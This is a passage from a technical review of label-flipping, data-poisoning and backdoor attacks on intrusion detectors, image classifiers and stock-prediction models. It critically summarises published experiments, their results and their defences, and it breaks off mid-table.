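Ariffin and colleagues, by contrast, cut a detector's accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%. The detector was a neural network that learned new kinds of attack in four rounds. Because a network trained only on new examples tends to forget old ones, the detector kept a small store of earlier flows and trained on them again in each round. The attacker could write to this store and gave every flow in it a wrong label chosen at random. The store held just 1% of each class's training flows, and larger stores gave almost the same result.

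The test set contained 227,723 flows, of which 174,421 were harmless. At 0.53% accuracy, the detector classified only about 1,200 flows correctly, so it must have raised false alarms on at least 99.3% of the harmless traffic. The detection rate is unknown. The detector may still have caught most attacks, because it distinguished seven kinds of attack, and assigning an attack to the wrong kind still raises an alarm.

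The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. The final round introduced only 3,545 new training flows, while a 1% store of the earlier classes would contain about 6,800, so roughly two-thirds of the examples in that round had wrong labels. Harmless traffic appeared as new data only in the first round, so every harmless flow used in later training came from the store, labelled as an attack.

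The detector did no better than one with no store, which had an accuracy of 0.52%. The two kinds of attack taught in the final round make up the same share of the test flows, so the contaminated detector probably recognised those and little else. Ariffin and colleagues argue that including harmless traffic in every round is more realistic, but they didn't test label flipping in that setting. Even a detector without a store finished with 77% accuracy in that setting, so flipping the stored labels would probably do less harm.

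*Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of poisoning on three datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices. The four are flipping labels, injecting extreme values, adding artificial outliers, and altering malicious flows to resemble harmless ones. Label flipping did the most damage, reducing accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and a neural network were affected most, while a random forest and boosted trees were more stable.

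The ranking is difficult to interpret because the paper doesn't state how much of the data each attack changed. Label flipping might have done the most harm only because it affected the most examples. Without a contamination rate, we also can't calculate a damage ratio, and the paper gives no false alarm rates. Accuracy is again a poor measure of detection, even in the clean results. On one dataset, the random forest had an accuracy of 99.29% but an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, of only 74.24%.

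None of the four experiments compared optimised label flips with random ones. Muallem and colleagues flipped labels at random, Ariffin and colleagues flipped every label in the store, Ajmal and colleagues used no knowledge of the model, and Wulnye and colleagues don't explain how they chose which labels to flip. The results show that wrong labels can damage an intrusion detector under some conditions, but not whether PGA or the 2021 attack would do more damage than random flips.

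### Poisoning a model of normal traffic

The best-known poisoning attack on a network detector involved no labels. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a detector for a backbone network, which carries traffic between cities. The detector measured the traffic volume on each link every five minutes. It used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns in how a set of numbers varies together, and raised an alarm when the measurements didn't fit the four strongest patterns.

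An attacker planning to flood part of the network could prepare by adding irregular extra traffic along the same route. The detector would then learn that large swings there were normal. On data from Abilene, an American research network, the detector originally missed 4% of attacks. After a week in which the attacker added an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links, it missed 24%. A slower version, which the researchers called the "Boiling Frog" strategy, increased the traffic by 5% a week, and after three weeks the attacker had a 50% chance of going unnoticed.

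Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues examined these attacks further in a follow-up paper, *Antidote* (2009), and developed a defence based on robust statistics, which limit the influence of unusual measurements. Poisoning had little effect on the new detector, according to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017). The survey also covers detectors that compare traffic with a continually updated average. Kloft and Laskov proved that an unrestricted attacker can poison such a detector, but that suitable outside constraints can make this arbitrarily difficult.

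The Boiling Frog strategy and label flipping can both make a detector miss attacks, but they require different access. A Boiling Frog attacker must control traffic at one point in the network and be willing to wait, but doesn't need access to the training database. Label flipping requires access to that database or to whatever produces the labels, and it can take effect the next time the detector is trained.

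### Backdoors in a few flows per million

Backdoors need far fewer poisoned examples than either of these attacks. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) altered a few training flows so that a neural network would learn to treat a certain feature pattern as a sign of harmless traffic. They report effective backdoors with as little as 0.001% of the training data poisoned. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed at about 97%.

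The success rate at that level depended on the attack and the pattern. In one test with password-guessing attacks, 28% of flows carrying the pattern got past the detector with 0.001% poisoned, 79% with 0.002%, and all of them with 0.005%. Patterns that combined two features often worked better.

This budget isn't comparable with the 15% of attack labels in the quantum experiment, because a backdoor has a narrow goal and Spelter and colleagues also changed features. Few ordinary flows contain the trigger pattern, so little of the training data counteracts the poisoned examples. When label flips are scattered, many similar flows with correct labels weaken their effect.

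Ariffin and colleagues also planted a backdoor in their detector's store. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but they estimate that 95–100% of attack flows carrying the trigger passed as harmless. Three of their nine estimates exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a success rate. They say this happened because their method counted some other errors as successes, and that the other six estimates were unaffected.

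### Who could change the labels

The attacker in the 2026 experiments is assumed to have privileged access. Ajmal and colleagues describe a malicious data supplier, and Ariffin and colleagues describe an intruder who has broken into the store of examples or the labelling system. An attacker with that much access to an organisation's security systems might have easier ways to avoid detection, such as switching off alarms, but corrupted labels could still work after the attacker loses access.

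Federated learning gives the attacker an easier route because each participant controls its own labels and the others never see its data. Muallem and colleagues suggest that the dishonest participant could be an insider or an organisation with a compromised labelling system. Mislabelling data in a federation is the closest parallel to spammers voting through their own accounts, but a federation of companies probably admits far fewer strangers than a webmail service.

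An outsider can always send traffic, and may be able to influence labels indirectly. If an attack is too new to match any signature, the operator's system may label it harmless. But the outsider has little control over which labels are wrong, so they couldn't flip the specific labels an algorithm chose.

For someone who does have access, labels are easier to change than traffic. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, point out that an altered network packet must still have a valid structure, whereas an image stays valid whatever its pixel colours. Changing a label doesn't alter the packet, so this constraint doesn't apply.

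### Errors in the benchmarks

Many of the labels in these experiments may have been wrong before the attack. *Network Intrusion Datasets* reports that users of CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor have found duplicated packets, badly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps and labelling problems. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) traces some of the errors to CICFlowMeter, which miscalculated features and misidentified protocols. Other researchers have since published corrected versions.

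Zaro started from a corrected version and still removed 384,774 of its 2,099,971 flows (18%) because they were exact duplicates or had identical features but different labels. Duplicates matter in label-flipping experiments because flipping one copy's label makes it conflict with the labels of the other copies. Ariffin and colleagues removed duplicates before their tests, while Muallem and colleagues don't mention doing so.

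Accidental errors can be more harmful than the same number of random flips. A program fault or a wrong start time tends to affect many similar flows at once, so the errors may be concentrated in one kind of attack. Zaro cites earlier work that found the errors in CICIDS2017 substantially changed the measured performance of detectors. When experiments add 5% or 10% of wrong labels to the original dataset, their "clean" results therefore come from data that already contains some wrong labels.

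### Laboratory traffic and real networks

The traffic is also unusually easy to classify. *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023) reports that even simple decision trees can perfectly identify the malicious flows in CICIDS2017. Flows from the same user are very similar, and one long exchange may become several flows. If researchers split the flows into training and test sets at random, the test set contains near-copies of the training examples.

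Zaro also divided the data by time instead of at random, training on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and testing on the rest. Detection of familiar attacks fell from almost 100% to between 96.2% and 99.8%, depending on the model, and false alarms rose from about 1% to about 1.5%. The drop is modest, but all the traffic came from the same network in the same week. Zaro describes the near-perfect results from the random division as an upper limit on performance in the field rather than an estimate of it.

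Scattered label flips probably look less dangerous when the data are easy to classify. When flows form tight groups, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones in every group until the attacker has flipped about half of them. This may be why the dishonest participant in the federated experiment still had a fairly accurate model after flipping 40% of its labels. Harmless and hostile flows may overlap more on a real network, so the same number of flips could do more harm there.

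The share of attacks in the traffic is also unrealistic. Attacks make up 23% of the flows in Ariffin and colleagues' version of CICIDS2017 and 57% of Ajmal and colleagues' training pool. On a network where one flow in a thousand is an attack, relabelling 15% of the attacks would change only 0.015% of all labels, and a false alarm rate of 2.8% would produce at least 28 false alarms for every real one. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* adds that researchers merge, reduce or drop classes in the dataset in different ways, which makes results reported on the same benchmark hard to compare.

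### Protecting the training data

Muallem and colleagues suggest testing each participant's model on a shared set of flows before accepting it. In their experiment, this test would have exposed the dishonest participant when it flipped 40% of its labels, but when it flipped 20%, its model's accuracy was still 99.82%, close to that of the honest participants' models. The test would also be less likely to catch a participant who relabelled a single rare kind of attack, unless the server checked the results for each kind separately.

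*SecureDyn-FL* (2026) describes a more elaborate check for federated detectors on internet-connected devices. The server groups the devices' updates by similarity, measures how far each one lies from the others, and compares it with the same device's earlier behaviour. It can then accept the update, give it less weight or reject it. This check is difficult because honest devices see different traffic, so their updates also differ.

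For a detector that stores old examples, Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting them against tampering, checking them for anomalies and periodically verifying their labels. Their label-flipping attack makes accuracy collapse, so an operator who tests each new version of the detector before using it would notice and could keep the old one. A detector with the backdoor would pass this test. Wulnye and colleagues also recommend verifying labels, along with training methods designed to resist poisoning, but didn't test either.

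To find a backdoor, Spelter and colleagues compared the suspect model with a second one trained on a small set of trusted data, looking for features to which only the suspect model was unusually sensitive. The owner can then remove the suspicious training examples, or disable the parts of the model that respond to the trigger and train it further on clean data. Disabling those parts reduced the backdoor's success rate to 3% or less in four of five tests, but left it at 26% in the fifth. Both this method and the shared test set proposed by Muallem and colleagues require some data whose labels are known to be right, which is expensive to obtain on a real network.

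## Object classification

An object classifier takes a photograph and names what it shows, such as a cat or a truck. The most similar task the 2021 attack targeted was sorting single pixels by colour. Label contamination works differently on real object classifiers, both because they usually choose among many classes and because most are deep networks, which learn their own features from the pixels through many layers of computation.

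### Where image labels come from

People label many image collections by hand. *Jigsaw-ViT* (2022) describes one of them, Animal-10N, which has 50,000 training photographs of ten kinds of animal, gathered online. About 8% of its labels are wrong. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 50,000 small training photographs and 10,000 test photographs of ten kinds of object. CIFAR-10N is a variant in which people relabelled the same images. Its "Worst" version is meant to include as many of their mistakes as possible, and 40% of its labels are wrong.

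Labels can also come from text on the web. Clothing1M takes a million images and their labels from the internet. CLIP, a widely used image model, learned from 400 million images paired with text scraped from the internet, according to *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024). CLIP had no fixed list of classes, so the text served as the label.

Crowd workers or a trained "teacher" model can label images for another model. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) points out that both methods give a third party control over the labels but not the images. A crowd worker can mislabel only the images in their own batch, while someone who controls the teacher can influence every label.

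*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) lists human error, ambiguous images and automatic labelling as sources of wrong labels, and notes that even CIFAR and ImageNet, another standard benchmark, contain some. As with network traffic, the "clean" labels used in experiments therefore already include a few errors.

### From two classes to many

With ten classes, an attacker must choose which labels to flip and which of the nine other classes to assign to each. Only the first choice exists with two classes, where choosing 20 labels out of 300 allowed more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations. With ten classes, each of those combinations has 9²⁰ versions, for a total of more than 8 × 10⁴⁹.

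The nested problem also applies to object classification, but the methods for solving it need redesigning. PGA's target is the classifier that the victim would learn if every label were reversed, but with ten classes, a label such as "cat" has no single opposite. The 2021 attack compares the loss on an example's label with the loss on its flipped label, but each example now has nine possible flipped labels.

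Object classification also requires more careful measurement. Random guessing gives 90% error with ten equally common classes, compared with 50% with two, so the damage ratio can go higher. The contamination rate can be ambiguous. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives new labels to a random 20% of images but draws them from all ten classes, so some images get their old label back and only 18% of labels are expected to change. Overall accuracy can also hide a collapse in accuracy on a single class, as it did for trucks in *Poisoned Acoustics*. With 1,000 equally common classes, misclassifying every image of one class lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

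The sorting rule partly holds here. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many label flips it takes to change a model's answer for one test image. They used a kernel SVM that behaves like an extremely wide neural network, regularised so strongly that every training example has the same influence α whatever its label. PGA's approximation treats the α values as fixed, so it is exact for this model.

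The model's score for a class is then the sum of the similarities, Q, between the test image and each training image with that label. Suppose the model answers "cat" and the attacker wants it to answer "dog". Relabelling a similar cat as a dog narrows the gap between the two scores by 2Q, because "cat" loses Q and "dog" gains it. Relabelling a truck as a dog, or a cat as a truck, narrows it by only Q. The attacker makes the flips that narrow the gap most first, and stops when "dog" is ahead. Repeating this for every rival class and taking the smallest count gives the exact minimum number of flips needed to change the answer.

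If the attacker wants one particular wrong class, sorting no longer gives an exact answer, because that class has to beat all the others at once. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that this version is NP-hard, though they could calculate close upper and lower bounds. Their rule also applies to only one test image at a time. An availability attack has to damage many predictions, and the best label flips for one image may not change the prediction for another.

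### Random flips on digits and clothes

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), Khan and Abusaqer compared how random label flips among ten classes affect simple classifiers. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images each from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in the same format. They then chose training images at random and gave each one a random wrong label, without optimising any part of the attack.

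The table gives accuracy on clean labels, in percent, and the percentage points lost at each contamination rate.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Lost at 5% | Lost at 10% | Lost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
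| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The random forest never lost more than 0.75 points of accuracy, which is 15 test images. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of this size could be due to chance. On Fashion-MNIST, the forest lost less with 20% of labels changed than with 5%. The linear models' losses are clearer but still small for the number of labels changed. The damage ratio for logistic regression on MNIST at 20% is 0.35.

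These results don't show that forests resist designed flips. They also seem to conflict with those of Bhargava and Stamp, whose random forest lost accuracy almost in proportion to the share of malware labels flipped, up to about 60%. But Bhargava and Stamp may have flipped the labels of the test set, which would also lower accuracy steadily, since even a perfect model would disagree with the flipped labels.

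### Why scattered mistakes do so little

In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) offer a theory of when wrong labels matter. They define the relative signal strength at a point as how clearly the noisy labels favour the right class there, compared with how clearly the clean labels do. If the true class of an image is certain, the signal strength is the probability that an image like it has the right label minus the probability that it has the most common wrong one. If a wrong label is more common than the right one, the signal strength is zero.

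For random flips, this is easy to calculate:

| Labels flipped at random | Signal with two classes | Signal with ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.11 |

When labels are flipped at random among ten classes, the wrong labels are spread across the other nine, so the right label remains the most common until 90% of labels have changed. Random flips are therefore a much weaker attack on a ten-class problem than on a spam filter.

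Where the signal strength is positive, more data can make up for the noise. Zhu and colleagues proved a bound on the extra error that is proportional to 1/(κ√n), where κ is the signal strength and n is the number of examples. With 40% of labels flipped, a learner would need roughly 3 times as much data with ten classes and 25 times as much with two. They also proved that ignoring the noise is close to the best possible strategy in the worst case.

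Where the signal is zero, more data doesn't help, which may explain why concentrated flips do more harm. An attacker who can flip 10% of the labels could give the same wrong label to just over half the images in a region containing almost 20% of the data. A flexible model that followed the majority would then misclassify the whole region, for a damage ratio of nearly 2. The theory assumes that label errors are random, so it is only a guide to what an attacker could do.

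### What deep networks do with wrong labels

A deep network can tolerate many random wrong labels or memorise them all, depending largely on how long it trains. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a network with two hidden layers and about 670,000 weights on all 60,000 MNIST training images. They gave wrong labels to a randomly chosen share of the images, made 200 passes through the data, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test images, in percent.

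| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Pass at which it occurred | Final test accuracy | Wrong labels memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6 | 109 | 98.5 | – |
| 20% | 97.3 | 6 | 85.5 | 98% |
| 40% | 96.5 | 5 | 65.9 | 98% |
| 60% | 94.8 | 4 | 43.0 | 97% |
| 80% | 86.3 | 3 | 20.0 | 96% |

After five passes with 20% of the labels wrong, the network still predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images. It began memorising the wrong labels only after about ten passes. The damage ratio was about 0.65 by the end of training, but would have been less than 0.1 if training had stopped at the best point. With 80% of the labels wrong, the final accuracy equalled the share of correct labels, as if the network were copying the label of a similar training image.

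Networks usually learn simple patterns first and memorise the exceptions later, according to research summarised in *ChronoSelect* (2025). This is probably because the correct labels in a class all push the weights in a similar direction, while random wrong labels push in many directions and largely cancel out. Once the network fits the correctly labelled examples well, they have little further effect on training. The mislabelled ones still produce large losses, and the network has enough weights to fit them one by one. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) develops a theory of these two stages. In a test on 100 artificial examples, the network's accuracy on the mislabelled ones, measured against their wrong labels, fell to zero and then gradually rose.

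The contaminated networks in the table all fell slightly short of fitting every training label, but Baygorrea and Gomes got networks to fit them all with a different training algorithm. Stopping training early avoids most of the harm, but they found the best stopping point using correctly labelled images, which the owner of a contaminated dataset may not have.

Networks also don't always learn correct labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks fitted wrong labels before correct ones when every update used the whole training set instead of a small batch. This happened mainly on arithmetic problems, but also with a three-layer network on MNIST. An attacker might also be able to reverse the order with carefully chosen wrong labels.

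### BadLabel

*BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) extended PGA to deep networks and many classes. Its goal was to create label noise that would defeat methods designed for training on unreliable labels.

The attacker gives every pair of an image and a class an affinity score, starting at 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The attacker then trains a network on the clean data and updates the scores after each pass. With the usual loss for classification, the update is:

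> new score = old score + α · log p

where p is the probability that the network currently gives to that class for that image, and α is a small step size. Since log p is negative, and most negative for the least likely classes, those classes lose the most. The scores are rescaled after each update. After the last pass, the attacker sorts the images by their lowest score and works down the list, changing each label to the class with that score until the budget runs out.

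The attack therefore picks the labels that were least likely according to the network's outputs throughout training. These flips tend to lie far from class boundaries and cluster together, much like the most damaging flips in the two-class experiments. But the network used to choose them never trains on the altered labels. *BadLabel* thus avoids solving the nested problem, and a better search might do more damage.

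The next table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet, an ordinary deep network, on CIFAR-10. "Final" is the average accuracy over the last ten passes.

| Labels changed | Random: best | Random: final | BadLabel: best | BadLabel: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.2 | 82.6 | 76.8 | 75.3 |
| 40% | 79.9 | 64.8 | 58.8 | 55.7 |
| 60% | 69.8 | 41.4 | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| 80% | 43.0 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 13.4 |

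With 40% of labels changed, the designed flips did 9 points more damage than random ones by the end of training. When each network was measured at its best point in training, the gap was 21 points. Designing the flips helped the attacker mainly because stopping training early then helped little, as the network fitted the wrong labels from the start.

Zhang, Song and colleagues don't report this network's accuracy on clean labels. It reached 88% with a milder kind of label noise, so its clean accuracy was presumably at least 88%. The final damage ratio at the 40% budget would then be between 0.8 and 1.1, somewhat below the ratios of about 1.3 for the 2021 attack on Spambase. The smallest budget tested was 20%, or 10,000 labels, so the results don't show what a few hundred well-chosen flips would do.

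Poisoned labels chosen with a ResNet also worked against a DenseNet, a different type of deep network. With 40% of labels changed, the DenseNet's best accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 83.4% for random flips.

Methods designed for noisy labels lost even more accuracy. DivideMix treats the labels of examples with a small loss as probably correct and learns from the other examples without their labels. Its final accuracy was 94.7% with 40% random noise but 57.7% with the same amount of BadLabel noise, hardly better than ordinary training. However, ProMix still reached 94.6% with 20% BadLabel noise, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, another method did better with BadLabel noise than with random noise.

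The researchers also proposed a defense, Robust DivideMix, which changes the labels slightly during training and identifies the wrong ones by their larger rise in loss. It raised final accuracy to 86.0% with 40% BadLabel noise, but only to 25.2% with 80% noise.

In later work, "BadLabel" can mean this repair instead of the attack. *Mitigating Label Noise using Prompt-Based Hyperbolic Meta-Learning in Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2024) uses the repair as a baseline for recognising objects in unfamiliar visual styles after training on noisy labels. It was one of the better existing methods, but its accuracy on known classes was only 47.6% with 20% random noise. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) supports the broader point that the pattern of wrong labels matters as well as their number. It covers 90 combinations of dataset, corruption type and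 severity, in which degraded examples lead to wrong labels. DivideMix and another popular method failed in ways they did not when unreliable labellers caused a similar share of errors.

### Label-only backdoors

As with intrusion detectors, a backdoor needs far fewer poisoned examples than general damage does. Dey and Islam reproduced FLIP, the label-only attack mentioned earlier, on CIFAR-10. With 3% of the labels changed, the network assigned 99.7% of test images from one class to the attacker's chosen class when they carried the trigger pattern. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. An owner might mistake that loss for normal variation, whereas a model trained with 40% BadLabel noise is visibly poor. A different trigger worked only 32% of the time in their tests, compared with 99.9% in the original study. Dey and Islam also write that the attacker's network need not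 match the victim's, which conflicts with the failed transfers described earlier. Image features learned without the contaminated labels can help expose the flipped labels.

### Newer networks and pretrained features

Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, have replaced older designs in many applications, but they don't seem inherently more resistant to wrong labels. In *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (2024), a transformer trained from scratch on ImageNet lost more accuracy than a ResNet as the share of randomly flipped labels rose to 30%. *Investigating the Robustness of Vision Transformers against Label Noise* (2024) reports that transformers for medical images needed pretraining to tolerate noise, and that a large one began to overfit wrong labels even with pretraining.

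*EReLiFM* (2025) compares networks trained to recognise known objects in new visual styles and reject unfamiliar ones. Replacing a ResNet with a transformer raised one existing method's combined score by 6.8 points with 20% random label noise, 8.9 points with 50% and 0.2 points with 80%. The transformer might have scored higher with clean labels too, so these gains don't show that label noise harmed it less.

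Pretraining makes a bigger difference when it doesn't use labels. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) describes DINOv2 and DINOv3, two families of transformers that learn from large image collections without labels. A developer can keep such a network fixed, use its output as features, and train only a linear classifier on them. Someone who tampers with the developer's labels can affect the linear classifier but not the features.

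Zhu and colleagues did this with DINOv2, without correcting for label noise. Their linear classifier reached 95.7% accuracy when trained on the "Worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, compared with 99.3% on clean labels. Since 40% of the "Worst" labels are wrong, the damage ratio is about 0.09. DivideMix and Robust DivideMix, which trained whole networks on the same labels, reached 92.6% and 92.7%. The wrong labels were honest human mistakes, though, and flips designed against the linear classifier could do much more damage.

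Pretrained features can also strengthen the case for linear surrogates. The earlier transfer experiments gave little reason to expect a linear surrogate on raw pixels to match a deep network, and BadLabel used a deep surrogate instead. But if the victim is a linear classifier on fixed features that the attacker can also compute, a linear surrogate should again match it well. The 2021 attack could then run almost unchanged on any two classes, although none of these experiments tested this.

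Attack experiments give a lower limit on the possible damage, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculated an upper limit that holds for any choice of label flips. On CIFAR-10, with features learned without labels, their strongly regularised model was guaranteed to keep classifying some test images correctly after any 1,000 training labels (2%) were flipped. The guarantee is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the strong regularisation can lower accuracy on clean data.

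## Stock prediction

Stock labels are unusually easy to check because a program can work them out from later prices, whereas a person has to decide what a photograph shows. The closest data the 2021 paper tested were credit applications, so evidence about share prices has to come from other work. Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test in *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*. Their label flips turned a simulated profit into a loss but hardly changed the model's accuracy.

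### From prices to labels

A developer turns a price series into training data by choosing a window, which is the run of past prices the model receives, and a horizon, which is how far ahead the model predicts. In the simplest scheme, the label is "buy" if the price at the end of the horizon is higher than at the end of the window, and "sell" if it is lower. The developer then moves the window forward a day to produce the next example.

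Suppose a share closes at 100, 102, 101, 103, 104, 102, 105 and 107 on eight consecutive days. A three-day window and a two-day horizon give four labelled examples:

| Window | Prices in the window | Price two days later | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | 100, 102, 101 | 104 | Buy |
| Days 2–4 | 102, 101, 103 | 102 | Sell |
| Days 3–5 | 101, 103, 104 | 105 | Buy |
| Days 4–6 | 103, 104, 102 | 107 | Buy |

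The window for days 5–7 has no label until day 9. A developer who tests a model on past data must apply the same delay, or the model will learn from prices that no trader could have known at the time. *When Price Charts Rhyme* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a window of 20 trading days and a horizon of five, and adds an example to its historical library only after those five days have passed.

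The system draws each price history as a chart, finds the 1,000 most similar charts from the past, and averages the returns that followed them. It uses these returns instead of buy and sell labels. Falsifying one return by 10 percentage points would move the forecast by only 0.01 points. Scattered errors would therefore do little harm, but errors in the same direction across many returns would not average out.

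### Changing a label that anyone can recompute

Many organisations hold copies of a large company's share price history. Anyone who has an accurate copy and knows the window, the horizon and the labelling rule can recompute every label and find the altered ones. For spam reports and photographs, a person has to look at the example again to check its label.

Editing the stored labels can therefore work only until the owner recomputes them. A change to the labelling program would last longer, because the program would produce the same wrong labels each time it ran. A dishonest data supplier could send false prices, and the labels would then match the prices in the owner's database but not another supplier's. Gallagher and colleagues consider attacks involving malicious employees, network breaches and stolen data. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) consider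 training data hard to control in practice, because trading systems are highly secure.

The attacker's remaining option is to move the market itself. The altered price is then genuine, so recomputing the label gives the same result. In *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, Chen and Zhu (2020) analysed this general kind of attacker, who changes the thing being measured instead of the record of it and tries to steer forecasts along a chosen path at the lowest cost. In a stock market that cost could be high, and as Gallagher and colleagues point out, other investors may push the price back. The cheapest labels to change this way belong to windows after which the price barely moved, since a small push can turn a tiny rise into a tiny fall, but these labels also have the least money at stake.

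Moving the market also changes the features. With a 30-day window and a 14-day horizon, one day's closing price helps determine two labels, as the starting price for one and the final price for the other, but it appears in 30 windows. Most of the change is therefore to the features, so this is not label contamination in the strict sense.

Recomputing labels works less well when the forecaster predicts something other than a market price. *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a buyer who forecasts a company's profits from its past quarterly results. The seller can shift sales or costs between quarters, sometimes legally, so that the buyer's model predicts growth. The buyer has no independent record of the profits to compare with the seller's figures.

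### A label-flip test on Google shares

Gallagher and colleagues used the daily price of Google shares from 2006 to 2018, training on 2006–2014 and testing on the rest. Each example was a 30-day window of prices, converted to daily changes. The model had to classify each window as "buy" or "sell", and the correct answer depended on the price 14 days later. The model was a small convolutional network, which detects short patterns wherever they occur in the input. It scanned only along the time axis, rather than in two dimensions as image networks do, and had two convolutional layers followed by two ordinary ones.

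To choose which labels to flip, the researchers trained a network on clean data and used a trading simulation to calculate a profit for each training window. They sorted the windows by profit, flipped the labels of the worst 10%, and trained a new network on the altered data. They chose 10% because about that share of the windows was disproportionately unprofitable. Eight or nine years of daily prices provide roughly 2,000 windows, so the attack changed about 200 labels.

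The clean network finished the trading simulation with a profit of $2,748, and the poisoned one with a loss of $915. The value of the loss function, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, rose from 2.65 to 5.8. Accuracy and a related measure that allows for unequal class sizes fell only slightly. The significant drop in accuracy reported in the paper's abstract refers to its two prediction-time attacks, not the label flips.

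Gallagher and colleagues suggest that profit fell further than accuracy because profit depends on the size of each price move, while accuracy counts every mistake equally. They had also chosen the flips by profit. This is a reasonable explanation, but chance could account for much of the result. The clean network had a loss of 4.95 in their tests of other attacks, and a loss of 2.65 after they retrained it from new random starting weights for the label-flip test. The two networks trained on clean data differed by 2.3, while the apparent effect of the attack was 3.15. They report only one poisoned network, so their results don't show how much the profit would have varied between runs.

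The clean network may also have been a poor forecaster. If the loss figures are averages per prediction, a network that always gave each answer a 50% chance would have scored about 0.69, far better than the clean network's 2.65. A network with a loss that high can still make money if it is right slightly more than half the time but much too confident when it is wrong. The profits are hard to interpret because the researchers don't report the starting capital or trading costs, or compare the profits with those from holding the shares.

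The experiment had no baseline with randomly flipped labels either, so it is unclear whether profit fell because of which labels were chosen or whether any 200 wrong labels would have had the same effect on such an unstable model.

The attack also chose labels quite differently from the 2021 attack, which starts with examples that the clean model gets right by the widest margin. If the simulated trades followed the clean network's predictions, as they did when the researchers measured the damage, then a trade lost money because the network had predicted the wrong direction. For example, if the network predicted "buy" before a steep fall, the true label is "sell", and flipping it to "buy" makes it match the network's mistake. The attack would therefore reinforce the clean network's most expensive errors. This could also explain why accuracy barely changed, since the new labels would mostly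 match what the network already predicted. Gallagher and colleagues describe their attack in the same terms as ALFA, as producing a high loss under the original classifier, but on this reading the original classifier would already fit the flipped labels well.

### The survey's 130% figure

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, makes the Google result sound more general than it is. It cites the 2022 experiment for the claim that flipping only 10% of the samples "increases losses by more than 130%".

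The original paper doesn't support the survey's claim that loss increased by 133%. In one simulation, the clean network made a final profit of $2,748, so there was no financial loss to increase, and the poisoned network lost $915. Final profit therefore fell by $3,663, or 133%, which is probably where the survey's figure comes from. The claim would also be wrong if "loss" meant the loss function, which rose by 119%.

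Even the corrected percentage is not very informative, because it depends on how much the clean model earned. If the clean profit had been $500, the same fall of $3,663 would have been 733%. The dollar amounts are clearer, but they can't be converted into a rate of return without the starting capital.

Zeng and colleagues also write that the experiment used stock prices and futures returns, but it used only Google shares. They say the attack did "maximal financial damage", but the experiment didn't compare it with any other label-flipping attack. They then argue that random flips can be comparably harmful, citing, among other evidence, an experiment on insurance claims in which 5% random flips reduced the share of fraud detected from 88% to 47%. The two results come from different tasks and models, so they don't show which way of choosing labels does more damage.

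### Why accuracy and profit diverge

The direction of a share price is hard to predict, and a model that is right 53% of the time may be worth using. Its error is 47%, three percentage points below guessing. An attacker who changes 10% of the labels and makes the model no better than guessing may wipe out the trader's whole profit, yet the damage ratio is just 0.3, lower than for almost any of the designed attacks on spam or images.

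In this hypothetical example, a trader makes 1,000 trades of $1,000 each. On 950 ordinary days the price moves by 1%, so each trade gains or loses $10. On the other 50 days it moves by 8%, so each gains or loses $80.

| | Ordinary days: right / wrong | Large moves: right / wrong | Accuracy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
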